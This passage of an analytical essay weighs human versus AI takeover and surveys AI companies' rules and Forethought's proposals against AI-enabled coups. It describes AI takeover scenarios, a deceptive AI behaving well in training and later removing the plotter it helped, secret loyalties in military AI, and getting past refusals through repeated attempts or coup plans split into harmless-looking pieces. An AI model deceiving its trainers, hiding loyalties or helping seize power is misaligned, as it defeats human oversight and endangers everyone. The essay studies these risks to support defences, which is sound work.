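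Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does, and his case begins with how each acquires its values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from both when nobody is watching. Companies reward their AI models for being kind and honest, and can observe them far more closely than parents can observe a child.

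But we need to compare only the people and AIs that would seize power, and these are probably worse than average. Davidson illustrates this with a graph, and a made-up example gives similar results. Suppose a score measures how good someone's values are, and scores follow a bell curve around the average. Scores for future AI are more spread out because we know less about it. Suppose also that any person or AI scoring below 30 would seize power if they could.

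| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share below 30 | Average score of those below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 10 | 2% | 26 |
| AI systems | 60 | 30 | 16% | 14 |

The average AI in this example is better than the average person, but the average AI that seizes power is much worse than the average person who does. But Davidson thinks the example's assumption is partly wrong. Whether someone seizes power depends mainly on whether they respect the law and other people's rights, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. An AI with kind goals but no such respect might take over in order to do good. If seizing power were completely unrelated to long-term goals, the AIs that seized power would score 60 on average, and the people who did would score 50.

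The people most likely to take over would also tend to be narcissistic and ruthless, and some would want revenge. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to enjoy cruelty, but he admits that rulers with unlimited wealth might behave better than they did while seeking power, because they would have less to gain from hurting people. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a person who followed its advice could do equally well.

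Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong that he agreed with Davidson only for worlds in which alignment is easy. He expected companies to train future models more by rewarding results, which makes it harder to give them good values. Davidson himself mentions that a model trained mostly on automated tasks might learn to value efficiency more than kindness. Another reader objected, as Alexander did to Musk's plan, that an AI can behave well during training whatever its real goal is. This is a serious problem for Davidson's argument, which relies heavily on how pleasant current models are.

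Another reply was that an AI takeover is more likely to kill everyone than a human one. Almost nobody wants humanity to go extinct, and even a tyrant wants people to admire or fear him. As long as people are alive, their situation might improve. A critic answered that past tyrants needed other people for practical reasons, so we do not know what they would have done without that need. Hitler relied on his inner circle, but with enough AI he could have replaced them too. The critic also thought a dictator might prefer machines as companions, since engineers could make them funnier and friendlier than any human.

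The first side has the better argument about ordinary tyrants, because much of what people want involves other people. The argument fails for a strict hedonist, who would not need admirers.

A reader also suggested that most of the universe might turn out fairly well under a tyrant, because tyrants usually care much less about distant galaxies than about what happens near them. That is plausible for a tyrant who wants palaces and obedience, but the argument doesn't apply to someone whose explicit value covers all matter everywhere.

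Each kind of takeover may also make the other more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power and cannot easily have other people supervise it. If the AI secretly has different goals, the coup gives it an excellent opportunity to take over. Forethought also argues that a deceptive AI could help a plotter win and then remove him. Preventing human coups would therefore make some AI takeovers less likely too.

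### A problem of power as well as values

Carlsmith suggests viewing the whole problem as one of balance of power. People have never agreed on one set of values, and society does not need them to. Some of our neighbors might make terrible rulers of the universe, but we can live with them because laws, elections and other people's strength keep them from ruling it. He writes that our way of living together "involves a heavy dose of not having to find out" how they would rule.

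This explains why the fragility of value has caused so few disasters among people. Your neighbor's ideal universe might be worthless to you, but she cannot build it. It also suggests a test for AI that is easier to pass than having perfect values. Nobody has to be exactly right about what the universe is for, as long as no person or machine can take everything.

Carlsmith warns that a balance of power is not enough by itself. If many AI systems shared the world and each wanted a different office supply, the staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers might bargain and keep the peace, but humans could still be dead. People who want good things need enough power to protect themselves, although they do not need to rule everyone else.

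A balance of power that keeps a dictator from conquering the world may also keep the world from rescuing his victims. Concentrating AI makes another Pol Pot more dangerous, but giving everyone the most powerful systems also gives them to people like the Palm Springs bomber, who could then do more harm alone.

One LessWrong reader proposed a partial solution in which people let one another's AI systems scan their computers for work on biological or nuclear weapons. The AIs would report only what crossed a threshold both people had agreed to and keep everything else private. This could let more people have powerful AI without requiring one government to watch them all, but the reader admitted that it would need very broad agreement and might come too late.

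### What AI companies tell their models

If AI replaces the people who could refuse an order, it matters whether the AI can refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, counts a global takeover by people using AI, including Anthropic's own employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, compares Claude's role under the constitution to that of a conscientious objector. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to.

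Anthropic wants Claude to have no hidden agendas and to tell the truth about itself and its reasoning. A model that obeyed these honesty rules could not be secretly loyal to the company's boss, at least until someone retrained it.

An AI's refusal to help is a weak safeguard if the AI can be retrained. The first item in Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, a summary of the document, is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. This is reasonable because Claude's values might have turned out wrong, and people need to be able to correct them. But if the plotters of a coup controlled the training, a model that refused to help them and then accepted correction could lose its objection. The word "appropriate" leaves room to say that plotters have no right to retrain the model, but it does not prevent them from doing so.

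OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, relies more on fixed limits. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) rules out the use of its models for genocide, persecution or mass surveillance, among other severe harms, and calls for humanity to remain in control of AI. These limits would deny a would-be dictator many of his usual methods. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI also commits to avoiding concentration of power and says it will not support mass domestic surveillance. Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, warns in *Our principles* that a small group could end up holding power.

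Outside such limits, OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions even when the company might dislike the result. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey by what OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. This is a reasonable worry about concentrated power. But a coup can consist of many steps that each look acceptable. A plotter could ask one copy of a model to study the emergency laws, another to draft a speech and a third to plan troop movements for an exercise.

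A model also has little way of checking who is giving it orders. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves, and that people will falsely claim authority to get harmful help. In a constitutional crisis, two officials might sincerely claim the right to command the same army, and lawyers might disagree about who was right.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects to the word "constitution". A political constitution protects people by limiting their ruler's power, whereas Anthropic wrote its document mainly for Claude to read. The objection is correct about enforcement. The document restrains a user who wants help with a coup, but Anthropic can rewrite it, and citizens cannot sue the company for breaking it as they might with a bill of rights.

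Rules also matter only if models follow them. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader guessed that Claude was probably more cooperative and altruistic in simulated games than a typical Western person, but cautioned that the models had nothing of their own at stake. Sharing imaginary money is also weak evidence of how a model would respond to a general with a plausible legal argument. A useful test would include false claims of authority and plans divided into harmless-looking pieces.

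Even a high refusal rate may not stop a plotter. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 percent of the time and he can try 100 independent times, he has a 63 percent chance of getting help at least once. Monitoring helps, because the first refusal can alert someone. But Forethought notes that some employees use "helpful-only" versions of models, which have few safety limits, and that a chief executive could demand such a version without monitoring. The published rules would then not constrain the person most able to misuse the system.

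### Dividing control of AI

Forethought therefore wants protections that do not depend on the model alone. It recommends that companies let outside groups test their models and search the training data and code for secret loyalties. It also recommends security strong enough to stop senior executives as well as foreign spies, and wants companies to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups so that no small team has them to itself.

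For governments, it proposes that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose each supplier has a 10 percent chance of selling systems with a secret loyalty, each to a different person. With one supplier, there is a 10 percent chance that the whole robot army is compromised. With three suppliers that each provide a third of it, the results are different:

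| | One supplier | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the army is compromised | 10% | 27% |
| Most of the army is compromised | 10% | 3% |
| All of the army is compromised | 10% | 0.1% |

Using more suppliers makes a small betrayal more likely and a complete one much less likely. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the loyal systems can stop the disloyal ones, but less so if a third of the army can seize the capital before the rest reacts, as a few battalions have sometimes done. The suppliers also have to be independent, because if all three built their systems on the same company's model, one secret loyalty could affect the whole army.

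A centralized national AI project would undo much of this protection. Forethought advises governments to avoid one unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to make any such project resistant to coups from the start. Supporters of centralization can answer that a single project is easier to guard against theft, which matters because fanatics could steal a model they could not build. Althaus and colleagues recommend better security and control over computing power for this reason.

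A determined leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. Forethought concedes this but thinks some would be hard for one person to remove, such as terms of service that the technology enforces. It also argues that powerful people should want the protections now, while none of them knows who would win a struggle for control. This argument works best for rivals of roughly equal strength. Someone already far ahead would have less reason to accept the protections, and a fanatic certain of victory would have no reason to.
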